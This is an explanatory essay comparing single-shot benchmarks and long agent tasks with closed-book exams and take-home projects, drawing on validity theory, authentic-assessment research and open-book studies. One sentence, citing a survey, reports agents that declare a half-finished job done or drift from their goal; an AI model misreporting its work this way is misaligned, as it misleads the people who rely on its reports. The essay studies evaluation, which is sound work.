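# Open-resource projects and timed closed-book tests as measures of AI capability

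## The two kinds of test and the ways a test can misjudge ability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers and regulators use these tests to help decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies use them to find out whether it can take over particular tasks (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). In one common design, the system answers hundreds of short questions, each in a single attempt. In the other, it spends hours on one large project and can use a computer.

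Schools and employers have faced much the same choice with people for far longer. People take a closed-book test from memory, without reference works, tools or help from others. A take-home project is assessed work that they do unsupervised over hours or days, with whatever resources the rules permit. Authentic assessment means testing people on tasks that resemble the work the ability is needed for, under similar conditions. Its advocates hold that short closed-book exams misjudge what people can do. "Misjudge" can mean that an exam underestimates everyone's ability, ranks candidates in the wrong order, or predicts poorly how they will do later. Evidence for one of these complaints is often no evidence for the others.

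### An exam, a project and their AI counterparts

A master's course in statistics might have two assessments, an exam and a project. In the exam, students have three hours to answer thirty questions without notes while an invigilator watches. Graders follow an answer key that leaves them little to decide. For the project, each student gets a hospital's admission records on a Friday and has until Monday to write a report on whether a new triage rule shortened waiting times. Students work unsupervised and can use textbooks, software and the web. A lecturer marks each report by judgement.

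A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text as input and replies with text. For language models, the counterpart of the exam is a single-shot benchmark, a set of questions that the model answers in one response each, without acting on an environment. The model may produce pages of reasoning before it answers a statistics question, but it cannot run a calculation on a computer, see that the result looks odd and try again.

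The counterpart of the project is a long task for an agent, a language model that works through many steps, using tools and seeing their results. A model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its steps. For the hospital report, the scaffold might start by passing the model the assignment and a list of available tools. The model then produces a command, such as one that opens the file of admission records. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the model marks the report as finished or the budget runs out. If the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold has to shorten it or store parts of it elsewhere.

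*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold (software the survey calls a harness). An agent's score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

| Feature | Three-hour exam | Three-day project | Single-shot benchmark | Long agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | memory | books, software, web | what the model retains from training, plus the question | files, a command line, often web search |
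| Time | three hours | three days | one response per question | many steps, up to a budget |
| Helpers | none | friends, tutors, chatbots | none | sometimes other models or a person |
| Number of tasks | thirty | one | often hundreds | usually far fewer |
| Supervision | an invigilator | none | the evaluator controls all input | a record of the steps, if someone reads it |
| Grading | answer key | a lecturer's judgement | answer key | automatic checks, human graders or a model |

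Suppose the class averages 55 on the exam and 75 on the project. The students may be better at statistics than their exam scores suggest, and do well once they no longer have to remember formulas. The gap could also come from the extra time, help from a flatmate with a statistics degree, a topic that happened to suit this class, code copied from a website, or a lecturer who never gives a project less than 60. The table has six features, and if each had only two settings, there would be 64 possible tests. The exam and the project are two of those 64, and they differ in all six features, so comparing their scores can't show which feature caused the gap.

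The same goes for AI. Carro and colleagues break evaluations down into elements that an evaluator sets separately, including answer format, number of steps, number of exchanges with the user, tools, budget, evaluator and metric. If a model scores 90% on questions and an agent built on it completes 40% of long tasks, differences in any of these elements might explain the gap, as might the greater difficulty of the long tasks.

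An evaluator can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it and keeping the rest the same. For example, a three-hour exam could be repeated in the same hall with the same time limit and comparable questions, but with textbooks allowed. Any difference in marks can then be attributed to the textbooks. However, books may help only students who have time to open them, in which case the effect of books depends on the time limit and the evaluator has to vary both. Such comparisons are easier with AI because sitting an exam changes a student, while an unchanged model can take the same test many times under different conditions with no memory of earlier attempts, provided the scaffold keeps none.

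### What a score is evidence for

Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so we can't judge it until we know what someone wants to conclude from the score. A mark of 70 on an exam full of formulas may be good evidence that a student remembers formulas but poor evidence that a hospital should hire her as an analyst. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), takes the same view and adds that more ambitious claims need more support.

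*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) uses the blood test for prostate-specific antigen as an example. The test's results are consistent and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The test is still useful for monitoring men already diagnosed with the disease.

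Cook and Hatala also describe Kane's four steps from a performance to a decision, each of which can fail by itself. Suppose an agent's hospital report earns 80 out of 100. Scoring is the step from the report to the 80, and it fails if the mark doesn't reflect how good the report is. Generalization is the step from this report to others like it, and it fails if the agent would have earned a very different mark with different data. Extrapolation is the step from the test to real life, where the records are messier and a doctor comes back with questions. The last step, the decision, is whether performance of that quality is a reason to give the agent the job. A realistic project looks strong on extrapolation but weak on generalization, because it is only one task. The reverse is true of thirty exam questions. Messick describes this as a conflict between depth and breadth, caused by the time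 each long task takes.

Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. The disagreement is at least partly about vocabulary, because Kane also holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. The distinction is worth keeping because a benchmark might measure knowledge of programming rather well and still be a bad basis for deciding to let a model edit a bank's software.

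Psychologists call the ability a test is meant to measure the construct, and Messick names two major ways a test can miss it. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the ability, like a driving test that never leaves the car park. The statistics exam has this fault if no question involves messy data. A single-shot benchmark has it too if someone reads the score as a measure of performance on long tasks. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal, and none of these failures can show up in a single answer.

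Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. For example, difficult wording in a history test can lower the scores of poor readers. Scores can also be too high, as in Messick's example of a sight-reading test in which some of the musicians already know the piece. A model whose training text contained the benchmark's questions has a similar advantage. Another possible source of this variance is speededness, the degree to which a score depends on how fast a candidate works.

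What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, the ability a test is meant to measure, and people disagree about constructs. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, while the American mathematics teachers' council counted it as part of "mathematical power". Speed is quite relevant to whether someone can work in an emergency ward, but not to whether they understand statistics. Much of the argument over open-book and closed-book testing is about whether looking things up is part of the ability or a way around it.

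*The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* argues that calling a test "authentic" amounts to promising that it leaves out nothing important, and calling it "direct" amounts to promising that it lets in nothing irrelevant. Someone still has to check both promises. Messick holds that every assessment fails on both counts to some extent, and warns that realistic simulations are especially open to irrelevant clues because they contain so much context. The hospital project may well leave out more of statistics than the exam does.

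Reliability is how consistent scores, or the ranking of candidates, would be if the tester repeated the test with different tasks or graders, or on another occasion. If one lecturer gives a report 60 and a colleague gives it 80, the mark is unreliable. A reliable score can still be wrong in the same way every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, makes this point about benchmarks that produce consistent scores but cover too little of the ability they are meant to measure.

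The criterion is the outcome outside the test against which researchers check the scores, such as how well a new analyst does the job. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives training grades, supervisor ratings and scores on job knowledge tests as examples. Because the criterion can itself be a job knowledge test, a finding that an exam "predicts the criterion" may mean only that one written test predicts another.

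AI benchmarks often lack this sort of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues apply the psychologists' vocabulary to tests of language models. They screened 46,114 articles from six major research venues and reviewed 445 benchmarks closely. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* reports, and 27% chose at least some of their tasks by convenience. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the reviewed benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability or none at all, and that slightly under half gave no justification or evidence that they measured it. It concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which is stronger than these figures can support, because a benchmark may measure what its makers intended even if they never checked, although its users have no good way to tell.

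### Wrong level, wrong order, wrong prediction

Here are four invented candidates. The two project columns show two possible outcomes of the same project, and a supervisor rated each candidate out of ten two years later.

| Candidate | Exam | Project, outcome A | Project, outcome B | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 40 | 60 | 70 | 7 |
| Omar | 50 | 70 | 60 | 5 |
| Ines | 60 | 80 | 90 | 8 |
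| Karl | 70 | 90 | 80 | 6 |

In outcome A, everyone scores exactly twenty points higher on the project than on the exam. An employer who wants the best of the four picks Karl either way. An employer with a pass mark of 65 accepts only Karl based on the exam, but everyone except Ruth based on the project. At least one of the tests therefore misjudges the candidates' level for that employer's job. The exam scores are all too low if analysts will have books and time, and the project scores are all too high if they must spot errors in a meeting without looking anything up.

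In outcome B the average also rises by twenty points, but the order changes, with Ruth overtaking Omar and Ines overtaking Karl. Perhaps Ines is thorough and slow, and the exam's time limit lowered her score. Or perhaps hospital data suits her, and a project on crop yields would have put Karl back ahead of her. Psychometricians call this second possibility a person-by-task interaction, which means that different candidates do well on different tasks, so the order depends on the tasks chosen. The change in order would then have little to do with whether the test was an exam or a project.

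Karl came top of the exam and, in outcome A, top of the project too, but his supervisor rates him below Ruth, who came last in both. Two tests can therefore agree perfectly and both give worthless forecasts. The project in outcome B predicts the ratings much better, with only Karl and Ruth in the wrong order. This example shows nothing about real projects. If the ratings down the column had been 5, 6, 7 and 8, the exam would have predicted them perfectly. When two tests rank people differently, we can't tell from that alone which test to trust.

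Researchers usually put a number on such comparisons with the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. For scores *x* and *y* with averages x̄ and ȳ,

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

The exam and outcome B correlate at 0.6. The candidates' distances from the exam average of 55 are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and their distances from the project average of 75 are −5, −15, 15 and 5. Each pair multiplies to 75, so the products add up to 300. The squared distances add up to 500 on each test, and 300 divided by 500 is 0.6. The exam and outcome A correlate at 1. Both correlate with the later ratings at 0, and outcome B correlates with them at 0.8. In a large group with bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.5 means that if you pick two people at random, the one with the higher test score will also do better on the criterion about two times in three.

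The correlation between exam and project marks does not depend on the average of either. The National Research Council describes a correlation as expressing "the amount of consistent deviation from the means" that the same people show on two measures. Adding twenty points to every project mark leaves each person's deviation from the mean unchanged, so *r* stays the same. An exam can therefore have a correlation of 1 with the project and still greatly underestimate everyone's ability.

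That limits what evaluators of AI can borrow from research on people. The same council volume calls the correlation the heart of test validation. For selecting people, it is mostly enough, because a university that finds its exam too hard can lower the pass mark. Someone choosing between two models is in a similar position. But someone asking whether any current model can carry out a cyberattack, or whether an agent can finish a job that takes a person a day, needs to know the absolute level of ability. So does anyone who uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an agent has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. A strong correlation between written and practical tests in people is not enough to establish that level.

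## What research on authentic assessment has measured

The movement for authentic assessment began in American schools in the late 1980s and was mainly concerned with how tests affect teaching. Grant Wiggins, a school-reform consultant who believed he had coined the phrase, argued for it in two articles in 1989 and a shorter one in 1990. He objected that schools set short questions because they are cheap to mark, then infer from the answers how well students could do something much harder. In *The Case for Authentic Assessment* (1990), he compares this to inferring from a written test alone that someone can drive. He wanted students to do the harder task itself, such as running an experiment or revising a story until it works for a reader.

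Part of the argument is about measurement. A test that gives students no time to plan or revise fails to measure part of the ability, a problem called construct underrepresentation. But the argument is mostly about learning. Wiggins says the form of conventional tests is harmful because it leads students to believe that learning is cramming, and that the technical validity of standardized tests "should not be the issue". He estimates that marking costs about two dollars per student, compared with one cent for multiple choice, and justifies the expense by what teachers and students learn from the process. He also grants that multiple-choice tests can validly predict academic performance, and thinks conventional testing is "probably adequate" if the aim is merely to monitor performance.

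He repeated the concession in an article from ASCD, the publisher of the magazine *Educational Leadership*. There he compares a state test to a yearly medical check-up, which is "quick-and-dirty", though that doesn't make it wrong. His case for authentic assessment doesn't depend on short exams being inaccurate. This matters to anyone applying his case to AI, because AI evaluators mostly monitor performance.

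In a later blog post, *What is “authentic assessment”?*, Wiggins reprints a list of 27 criteria from 1989. Some concern the conditions of the test: no arbitrary time limits, tasks that students know in advance, and some collaboration and research of their own. Others concern grading, fairness and whether the task is engaging. He admits the list now seems "unwieldy". It also makes a poor hypothesis, because if a test met all 27 criteria and beat an exam at something, researchers wouldn't know which criteria had mattered.

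### Five dimensions of authenticity

Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner (2004), in *A Five-Dimensional Framework for Authentic Assessment*, reduced the literature to something more manageable. They call an assessment authentic if it requires the same combination of knowledge, skills and attitudes that students would need in a "criterion situation", meaning a situation from professional life. An assessment can resemble that situation more or less closely on each of five dimensions. Here they are for the hospital report from the previous section, with a counterpart for an AI agent:

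| Dimension | Testing a hospital analyst | Testing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | records with the gaps and errors that real ones have | the same records |
| Physical context | the software, books and days an analyst would have | the tools, files and budget the agent would have in use |
| Social context | colleagues, if analysts there work with colleagues | people or other models, if the agent would work with them |
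| Result or form | a report, and a doctor's questions about it | a report, and follow-up requests |
| Criteria | whether the hospital could act on the report | the same |

Gulikers and colleagues treat resources and time as part of a test's physical context, and other people as part of its social context. Having more of any of these does not necessarily make a test more authentic. They point out that some professional work takes days and some requires a reaction in a split second. They also disagree with writers who treat collaboration as a mark of authenticity, and argue that a test should be individual if people normally do the job alone. In one of their examples, an army mechanic has to find the fault in a jeep. A cramped space with few tools makes this test more authentic than a clean garage with every conceivable tool, because the soldier may have to do the job in a war zone.

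The framework therefore supports open-book, untimed projects only for jobs that people do with reference materials and ample time. If a company wants a model to answer customers' questions in two seconds from what it retains from training, a single-shot benchmark is the more authentic test.

Gulikers and colleagues claim that authentic assessments have higher construct validity than traditional tests for measuring competencies. They base this on three conditions: the tasks reflect the competency, represent real problems from the field, and require the thinking that experts use. A test that met all three would measure the competency rather well, almost by definition, but scores are needed to establish whether a particular test meets them. Their study instead asked students and teachers at a nursing college for their opinions on whether the framework was complete and which dimensions mattered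 most. A follow-up by Gulikers, Bastiaens and Kirschner, *Authentic assessment, student and teacher perceptions*, also studied perceptions, using a questionnaire.

A single project can also fail to meet the framework's standard. The "result or form" dimension calls for a full array of tasks and several indicators, "not just one task or test", according to a summary by the University of Houston-Downtown.

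### Teaching better and measuring better

The claim that projects are better than exams can mean that students learn more from projects or that project marks are more accurate, and testing each of these takes a different kind of experiment.

To compare how much students learn from exams and projects, a lecturer could randomly assign half a statistics class to a closed-book exam and the other half to a take-home project, then give everyone the same surprise quiz six weeks later. If the project group averages 62 on the quiz and the exam group 58, and the difference is too large to be chance, students learned more from the project. The exam and the project are treatments, like two drugs in a medical trial, and the quiz is the measuring instrument. The lecturer has to assume the quiz is accurate, and the experiment doesn't check whether a student who got 70 on the project deserved that grade.

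To compare accuracy, researchers would have the same students do both the exam and the project, then see which marks correlate better with a criterion, such as how well the students later work as analysts. Correlations ignore the average, so researchers would need another measure to find out whether either test gets the level right, such as the share of students on each side of the pass mark who later do the job satisfactorily.

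An assessment can help students learn without measuring their individual abilities well. If students help each other until everyone hands in an excellent report, they may all learn a great deal, but their marks won't distinguish between them. A surprise exam without feedback could distinguish between students while teaching them little.

Most of the teaching claim doesn't apply to AI, because an unchanged model won't cram for a benchmark. However, Wiggins quotes the researcher Lauren Resnick's line that "What you assess is what you get", and this may well hold for AI developers, who have reason to work on whatever raises scores on prominent benchmarks. That would be a reason to build long agent tasks even if short questions ranked models equally well, but it would not make the scores on long tasks more accurate.

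### What the reviews counted

Bengtsson (2019), in *Take-Home Exams in Higher Education*, reviewed research on exams that students take unsupervised, over days, wherever they like. He searched five databases and Google Scholar, read 68 works in full and kept 35. His six research questions covered the exams' advantages and disadvantages, their risks, the levels of learning they suit, question design, study habits and retention, and whether the exams promote higher-order thinking, but not whether the marks are accurate.

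The 35 works most often cite lower anxiety, the chance to test higher-order thinking, and saved classroom time as advantages of take-home exams. The main disadvantage is cheating. Bengtsson concludes that take-home exams may be preferable for the upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of learning from remembering to creating. He advises against them for the lowest level, where students can look up or copy the answers. But he found no research that specifically addressed which levels they suit, and he writes that "hard evidence is scarce" for the gains in higher-order thinking.

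Even on learning, the evidence is thin and contradictory. Only seven of the 35 works tested students' retention later. Two of these, both by Marsh, found that take-home exams harmed retention, two found that they helped, and one found no difference. Bengtsson counts 20 of the 35 works as "validated", roughly meaning that they are properly designed studies with sound quantitative analysis. These include Marsh's two but neither of the favourable ones. His classification is a little shaky, though, because he lists one of the favourable works as theoretical even though it is titled as an experimental study.

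There is even less evidence on accuracy. Bengtsson writes that take-home exams allow "a more accurate assessment" of higher-order skills, but cites only one work for this, a case study by López and colleagues (2011) that he does not count as validated. The reference list of *Take-Home Exams in Higher Education* includes two other works that may be relevant, both about take-home exams for professional recertification. Norcini and colleagues (1996) ask in their title how meaningful the scores are, but Bengtsson cites them on how to design questions. Giordano and colleagues (2005) analyse what happens to the questions once people have seen them, and he cites them on anxiety and higher-order thinking. At most three of the 35 works, then, bear on whether take-home exams measure more accurately.

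His own argument about accuracy is that a timed engineering exam cannot include questions on every course objective, and a student may need only half the marks to pass, so a pass doesn't show that the student has met all the objectives. A take-home exam has room for all of them. This is a fair point about coverage, but it supports longer tests in general. Several supervised sessions would also cover every objective, while a take-home project on a single topic would not.

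For anyone worried about the validity of take-home exams, Bengtsson recommends a scheme by John Bailey, a teacher who combined the two formats. Students hand in the exam and then take a second test home, without knowing their exam score. If the exam is out of *T* points, a student who scores *E* on it and *H* percent at home gets

total = *E* + ½ × (*T* − *E*) × *H*/100

A student who scores 36 out of 60 in the exam and 75% on the home test ends up with 36 + ½ × 24 × 0.75 = 45. The home test can therefore recover up to half the points lost in the exam. It can only raise a total, and it raises low totals most. A student with 54 points in the exam and the same 75% at home would get 56.25, so the gap between the two shrinks from 18 points to 11.25. This may be an excellent incentive to keep studying, but the formula can't be used to determine whether 45 describes the first student better than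 36 does.

The largest of these reviews, *A systematic literature review on authentic assessment in higher education* (Vlachopoulos and Makri, 2024), covers authentic assessment as a whole. Vlachopoulos and Makri started from 3,948 records and kept 94 papers, 67 of them empirical. They asked how studies link authentic assessment to "21st-century skills" such as critical thinking and collaboration, and what outcomes students, teachers and administrators report. They conclude that authentic assessment enhances key employability skills, and that resistance from some of those involved and a lack of training and resources hinder it.

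The 67 studies had 7,143 respondents, and about a fifth of them were teaching staff, who were not being tested. Of the studies, 23 were qualitative, 20 were quantitative and 22 mixed both approaches. Many used interviews, focus groups and opinion surveys. The outcomes include confidence, motivation, satisfaction and skills. One study found that projects for real clients could make undergraduates less satisfied. Vlachopoulos and Makri define employability as the ability to find, create and keep meaningful work. A student who says that a project made her feel ready for work gives some evidence about the teaching, but very little about whether her mark of 75 was right. The review's research questions did not include the accuracy of marks.

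Critics of high-stakes university finals argue that they reward cramming, make students anxious, disadvantage some groups and bear little resemblance to graduates' work. Psychologists have good evidence that taking tests helps people remember, but this favours frequent quizzes during the term over one big exam at the end. Critics also point out that universities seldom check the validity of their finals. Unchecked finals may still be accurate, as an unchecked benchmark may be, and the remedy would be to check both finals and coursework. Critics also note that students tend to get higher marks outside the exam hall, and conclude that coursework lets students show more of what they can do. Help or generous marking could also explain the gap, as it could for the statistics class that averaged 55 and 75.

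The most precise figures come from a comparison of open-book and closed-book exams. Permzadian and Cho (2025), in *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, combined 44 effects from 3,499 students in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. Their measure is *g*, the difference between two group averages in units of the spread of scores:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two groups' average scores on a test of learning, *s* is their pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a number just below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. The overall result was *g* = −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.75 to 0.32. On a test with a standard deviation of 12 marks, that is a difference of about −2.6 marks, with an interval from −9 to 3.8.

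The interval is too wide to support Permzadian and Cho's interpretation that the two formats are comparably effective. It includes both zero and a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation, which would matter a great deal to a teacher. If all 3,499 students had taken part in one experiment, split evenly between the formats, the interval would have been about an eighth as wide. Most of the width therefore probably comes from differences between studies' results, and which format works better may depend on the circumstances. The effect varied with the time between the exam and the later test, and closed-book exams compared better when learning was tested more rigorously.

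A companion review, *Does the Format of an Assessment Affect Learning?* (Permzadian and Cho, 2025), also found mixed effects on long-term learning. Its two robust findings were that students prefer open-book tests and that they forget at a lower rate after closed-book ones. The rate of forgetting is the percentage change from the initial test to the final one, which can mislead because some of an open-book score may come from the books rather than memory. Suppose one group scores 80 with books, another scores 60 without them, and both score 50 on a final test without books. The open-book group has "forgotten" 37.5% and the closed-book group 17%, though both know the same amount at the end.

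All 44 effects in the meta-analysis concern learning, so even a much narrower interval would not have shown which format measures ability better. Permzadian and Cho recommend more open-book exams because the format lowers anxiety and is accessible to different kinds of learners. Those are good reasons for a university, but neither applies to evaluating AI. Trials that compare candidates' scores with and without books come closer to what an AI evaluator needs.

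### Whether the term is too broad to test

By 2024 some supporters of authentic assessment had concluded that educators should stop using the term, though they still believed in the movement's aims. They objected that definitions now include relevance to work, collaboration, reflection, choice, messy problems and even social justice, and that some people also count a sufficiently realistic exam as authentic. If some exams are authentic, a claim that authentic assessments are better than exams partly compares authentic assessments with each other. These supporters proposed naming the particular features instead, but accepted that institutions might pick only the features that suited them.

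Vlachopoulos and Makri, writing in the same year, argue instead for a broader definition centred on students and their communities. They use "authentic" and "alternative" assessment interchangeably, though they recognise that alternative assessment includes methods with no link to a workplace. The techniques in their review range from counselling simulations in pharmacy to written essays. A broad definition helps reviewers find relevant studies that use another name. But if pharmacy simulations and essays both count, a finding that "authentic assessment" improves skills doesn't show which of them to use.

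Wiggins defined authentic tests differently, as "representative challenges within a given discipline", which need not be practical or set in the real world. His favourite example is from pure mathematics. Pythagoras' theorem relates the areas of squares drawn on the sides of a right-angled triangle, and he asks students whether the figures have to be squares. Any three figures of the same shape will work, because their areas are *ka*², *kb*² and *kc*² for the same *k*. A student could work on this alone, with a pencil and no books. By this definition, a hard mathematics problem given to an AI model without tools can also be authentic if it represents what mathematicians do.

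The critics seem to be right, at least for measurement. The claim that authentic tests are more accurate is too vague to check. A study could refute a more specific claim, such as that analysts' marks predict their later work better if they can use software during the test. The framework of Gulikers and colleagues is still useful as a list of things to specify, including which job the test should resemble and in what respects. AI evaluators have to specify most of them anyway, because they must decide which tools the scaffold offers and when the budget runs out.

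## Choosing whether to allow books, search and tools

The first difference between the statistics exam and the hospital project was what students could consult. In the best experiment on this difference, *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to take the same exam in one of four conditions. The physicians worked either from memory or with UpToDate, an electronic reference for clinicians, and had either the usual time or extra time. All were already certified by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), and the exam was a modified version of the one ABIM uses to check that certified doctors have kept their knowledge current.

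Many experts had argued for allowing electronic references in these exams, since doctors use them at work. But an exam also has to tell strong doctors from weak ones, and it would stop doing so if UpToDate handed everyone the answers. Lipner and colleagues therefore measured each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models of how people answer test questions. A common version is

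*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *P* is a person's chance of answering correctly, θ is the person's ability in standard deviations, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. If *a* is zero, everyone has the same chance, so the question is useless for ranking people.

Mean discrimination was 0.34 without UpToDate and 0.39 with it, and the 95% intervals (0.32 to 0.35 and 0.37 to 0.41) don't overlap. If these are values of *a* in the formula above, a doctor one standard deviation above average has a 58% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly from memory, and a doctor one standard deviation below average has a 42% chance. With UpToDate, their chances are 60% and 40%. So the test separated the doctors slightly better with UpToDate, perhaps because a doctor has to understand a case before she knows what to look up.

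Doctors also took longer with UpToDate, averaging 110.3 seconds per question compared with 79.2 seconds without it. In this model, the information a question gives about ability grows with the square of *a*, so an open-book question gave about 1.3 times as much information as a closed-book one but took 1.4 times as long. In an hour, a doctor could answer 45 questions from memory or 33 with UpToDate, and the 33 would give about as much information as 43 closed-book questions. For the same testing time, UpToDate therefore made almost no difference to how well the exam separated the doctors.

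Discrimination concerns the order of candidates rather than their level, so a reference that makes a question easier for everyone lowers *b* but can leave *a* unchanged. Even on order, the evidence is indirect, because no doctor took the exam both ways and so nobody could see whether individuals changed places. Lipner and colleagues found a strong single dimension in the answers and concluded that the exam measured the same factor with or without UpToDate, but that doesn't quite follow. If every open-book question depended half on medical knowledge and half on skill at searching, the answers would still have a single dimension, a blend of the two, but good searchers would have moved up. In practice, searching would probably help more on some questions than on others, which would tend to show up as a second dimension, so a big change in the order seems unlikely.

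The study tested only one reference. Three of its four authors worked for ABIM, which was planning to allow external resources from 2018, and UpToDate was a potential supplier. They disclosed this, and random assignment protects the comparison, but it would be good for an outside group to repeat the study with another reference.

*Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) has better evidence on how much references raise scores. It compares 546 physicians who took a recertification exam in a medical subspecialty between 2013 and 2016, some with access to references and some without. Adjusted for scores on the doctors' initial certification exam, the average was 534 with references and 473 without. The standard errors imply that this gap is about two thirds of a standard deviation among doctors with the same initial score, enough to move a doctor from the 50th percentile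 of that group to about the 75th. References might have raised scores further with more time, since doctors who had them were 13 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

### When books don't raise scores

In classrooms, access to books often doesn't raise exam scores. Durning, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations*, reviewed 37 studies, 30 of which dealt with exam performance. On balance, students did better in closed-book exams, particularly when they had prepared more for them. Students who expect to have the textbook may not bother to learn it. These studies therefore tend to measure the combined effect of having the book, which raises scores, and studying less, which lowers them.

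Durning and colleagues found too little evidence to justify using only open-book or only closed-book exams. Only five of the 37 studies they reviewed covered psychometrics and logistics, the category that includes score quality. Their search ended in June 2013, so the review provides little evidence about exams in which candidates can use the modern web.

A book can also be of little use because the answer isn't in it. Walland (2025), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, compared essays on *Othello* by students aged about 16. Some students had a clean copy of the play and others had none, with the same time per question and marking criteria. They had to explain what makes Shakespeare's portrayal of Iago so fascinating. Students can find quotations in the play, but they still have to work out the answer. The open-book essays scored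 about one mark higher out of 25, though with only 17 essays from each condition this could easily be chance.

In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (2021), Davies, McLean and colleagues tested whether books help mainly with facts. In 2019, 320 second-year medical students at Imperial College London took an end-of-year exam from memory. In 2020, because of the pandemic, the next year's 337 students took theirs remotely with free use of the internet. The researchers sorted the 128 multiple-choice questions in each exam into those that required only recall and those that required students to understand or apply something.

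| Questions | Closed book, 2019 | Open book, 2020 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 |
| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 |

Scores rose more on the recall questions, as Davies and colleagues had predicted. The difference is statistically significant but less than two percentage points, and scores on the harder questions rose nearly as much. Davies and colleagues suggest that students often miss the harder questions in a closed-book exam because they have forgotten a fact they need, even though they could have reasoned from it. If so, the closed-book exam underestimated their reasoning, as critics of these exams have always said. The other possibility is that students found the answers online.

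The comparison has weaknesses. Different students took the two exams, only 16 questions appeared in both, and nobody supervised the open-book one. In an earlier study, the same medical school found that its final-year students' median mark did not change when their exam became open-book. Something other than the internet may therefore explain part of the 14-point rise in second-year marks.

The school kept the same pass mark in both years, but the number of students who failed fell from 19 in 2019 to nine in 2020. The exam's reliability also rose, with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions rank the same students, going from 0.91 to 0.94. This is in line with the result for UpToDate, but Davies and colleagues warn that internet access could raise alpha merely because students search in similar ways and find the same pages. Students copying from each other could also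 raise alpha.

They also point out that an open-book exam measures skill at searching, especially when the answers are easy to find. Anyone can look up which receptor a drug acts on. It is harder to look up the answer to a question that gives a patient's haemoglobin level and leaves the student to notice the anaemia. Doctors need to search well, so a medical school may want to test this skill. But people with less educated parents tend to be worse at searching the internet, and an open-book exam could lower these students' rank for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

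### Models with and without tools

The comparison is cleaner with AI, because a model doesn't study less when it expects to have books. Developers often report scores with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions with text and images. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) introduced it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks. The scores below are for three models that newer ones have since overtaken. Those for Claude Mythos Preview come from a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Powerdrill's *Can Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex Break 40%*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lower score comes from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* and the higher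 one from Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |

Tools raised the scores of all three models. They also seem to have eliminated Gemini's lead over Opus, but it is less certain that they put Opus ahead. Gemini was 4.4 points ahead without tools and 1.7 points behind with them. With 2,500 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two models a standard error of about 1.4. Gemini's lead without tools is therefore too large to be luck, but Opus's lead with them could well be.

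Even this depends on whether the scores are comparable. The list that gives 44.4% for Gemini doesn't label which models had tools, though that score appears to have been achieved without them. Wizwand labels its scores as covering a subset of 2,158 questions without images, but its 53.1% for Opus matches the figure Powerdrill gives for the exam in general, so one of the labels may be wrong. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* objects that the official leaderboard leaves out tools and that other lists often mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part.

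Wizwand's top six models with tools are also within four points of each other, from 54.2% down to 50.2%. When scores are that close, almost any change to the test can reorder them. Mythos Preview, by contrast, leads the other two models in the table by more than ten points with or without tools, so an evaluator who only wants to know which of the three is best would pick the same one either way.

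Allowing tools can change an evaluator's conclusion about whether a model has reached a particular level. With a threshold of 50%, Opus fails without tools and passes with them. People who deploy or misuse the model will probably give it tools, so the score with tools is usually the relevant one.

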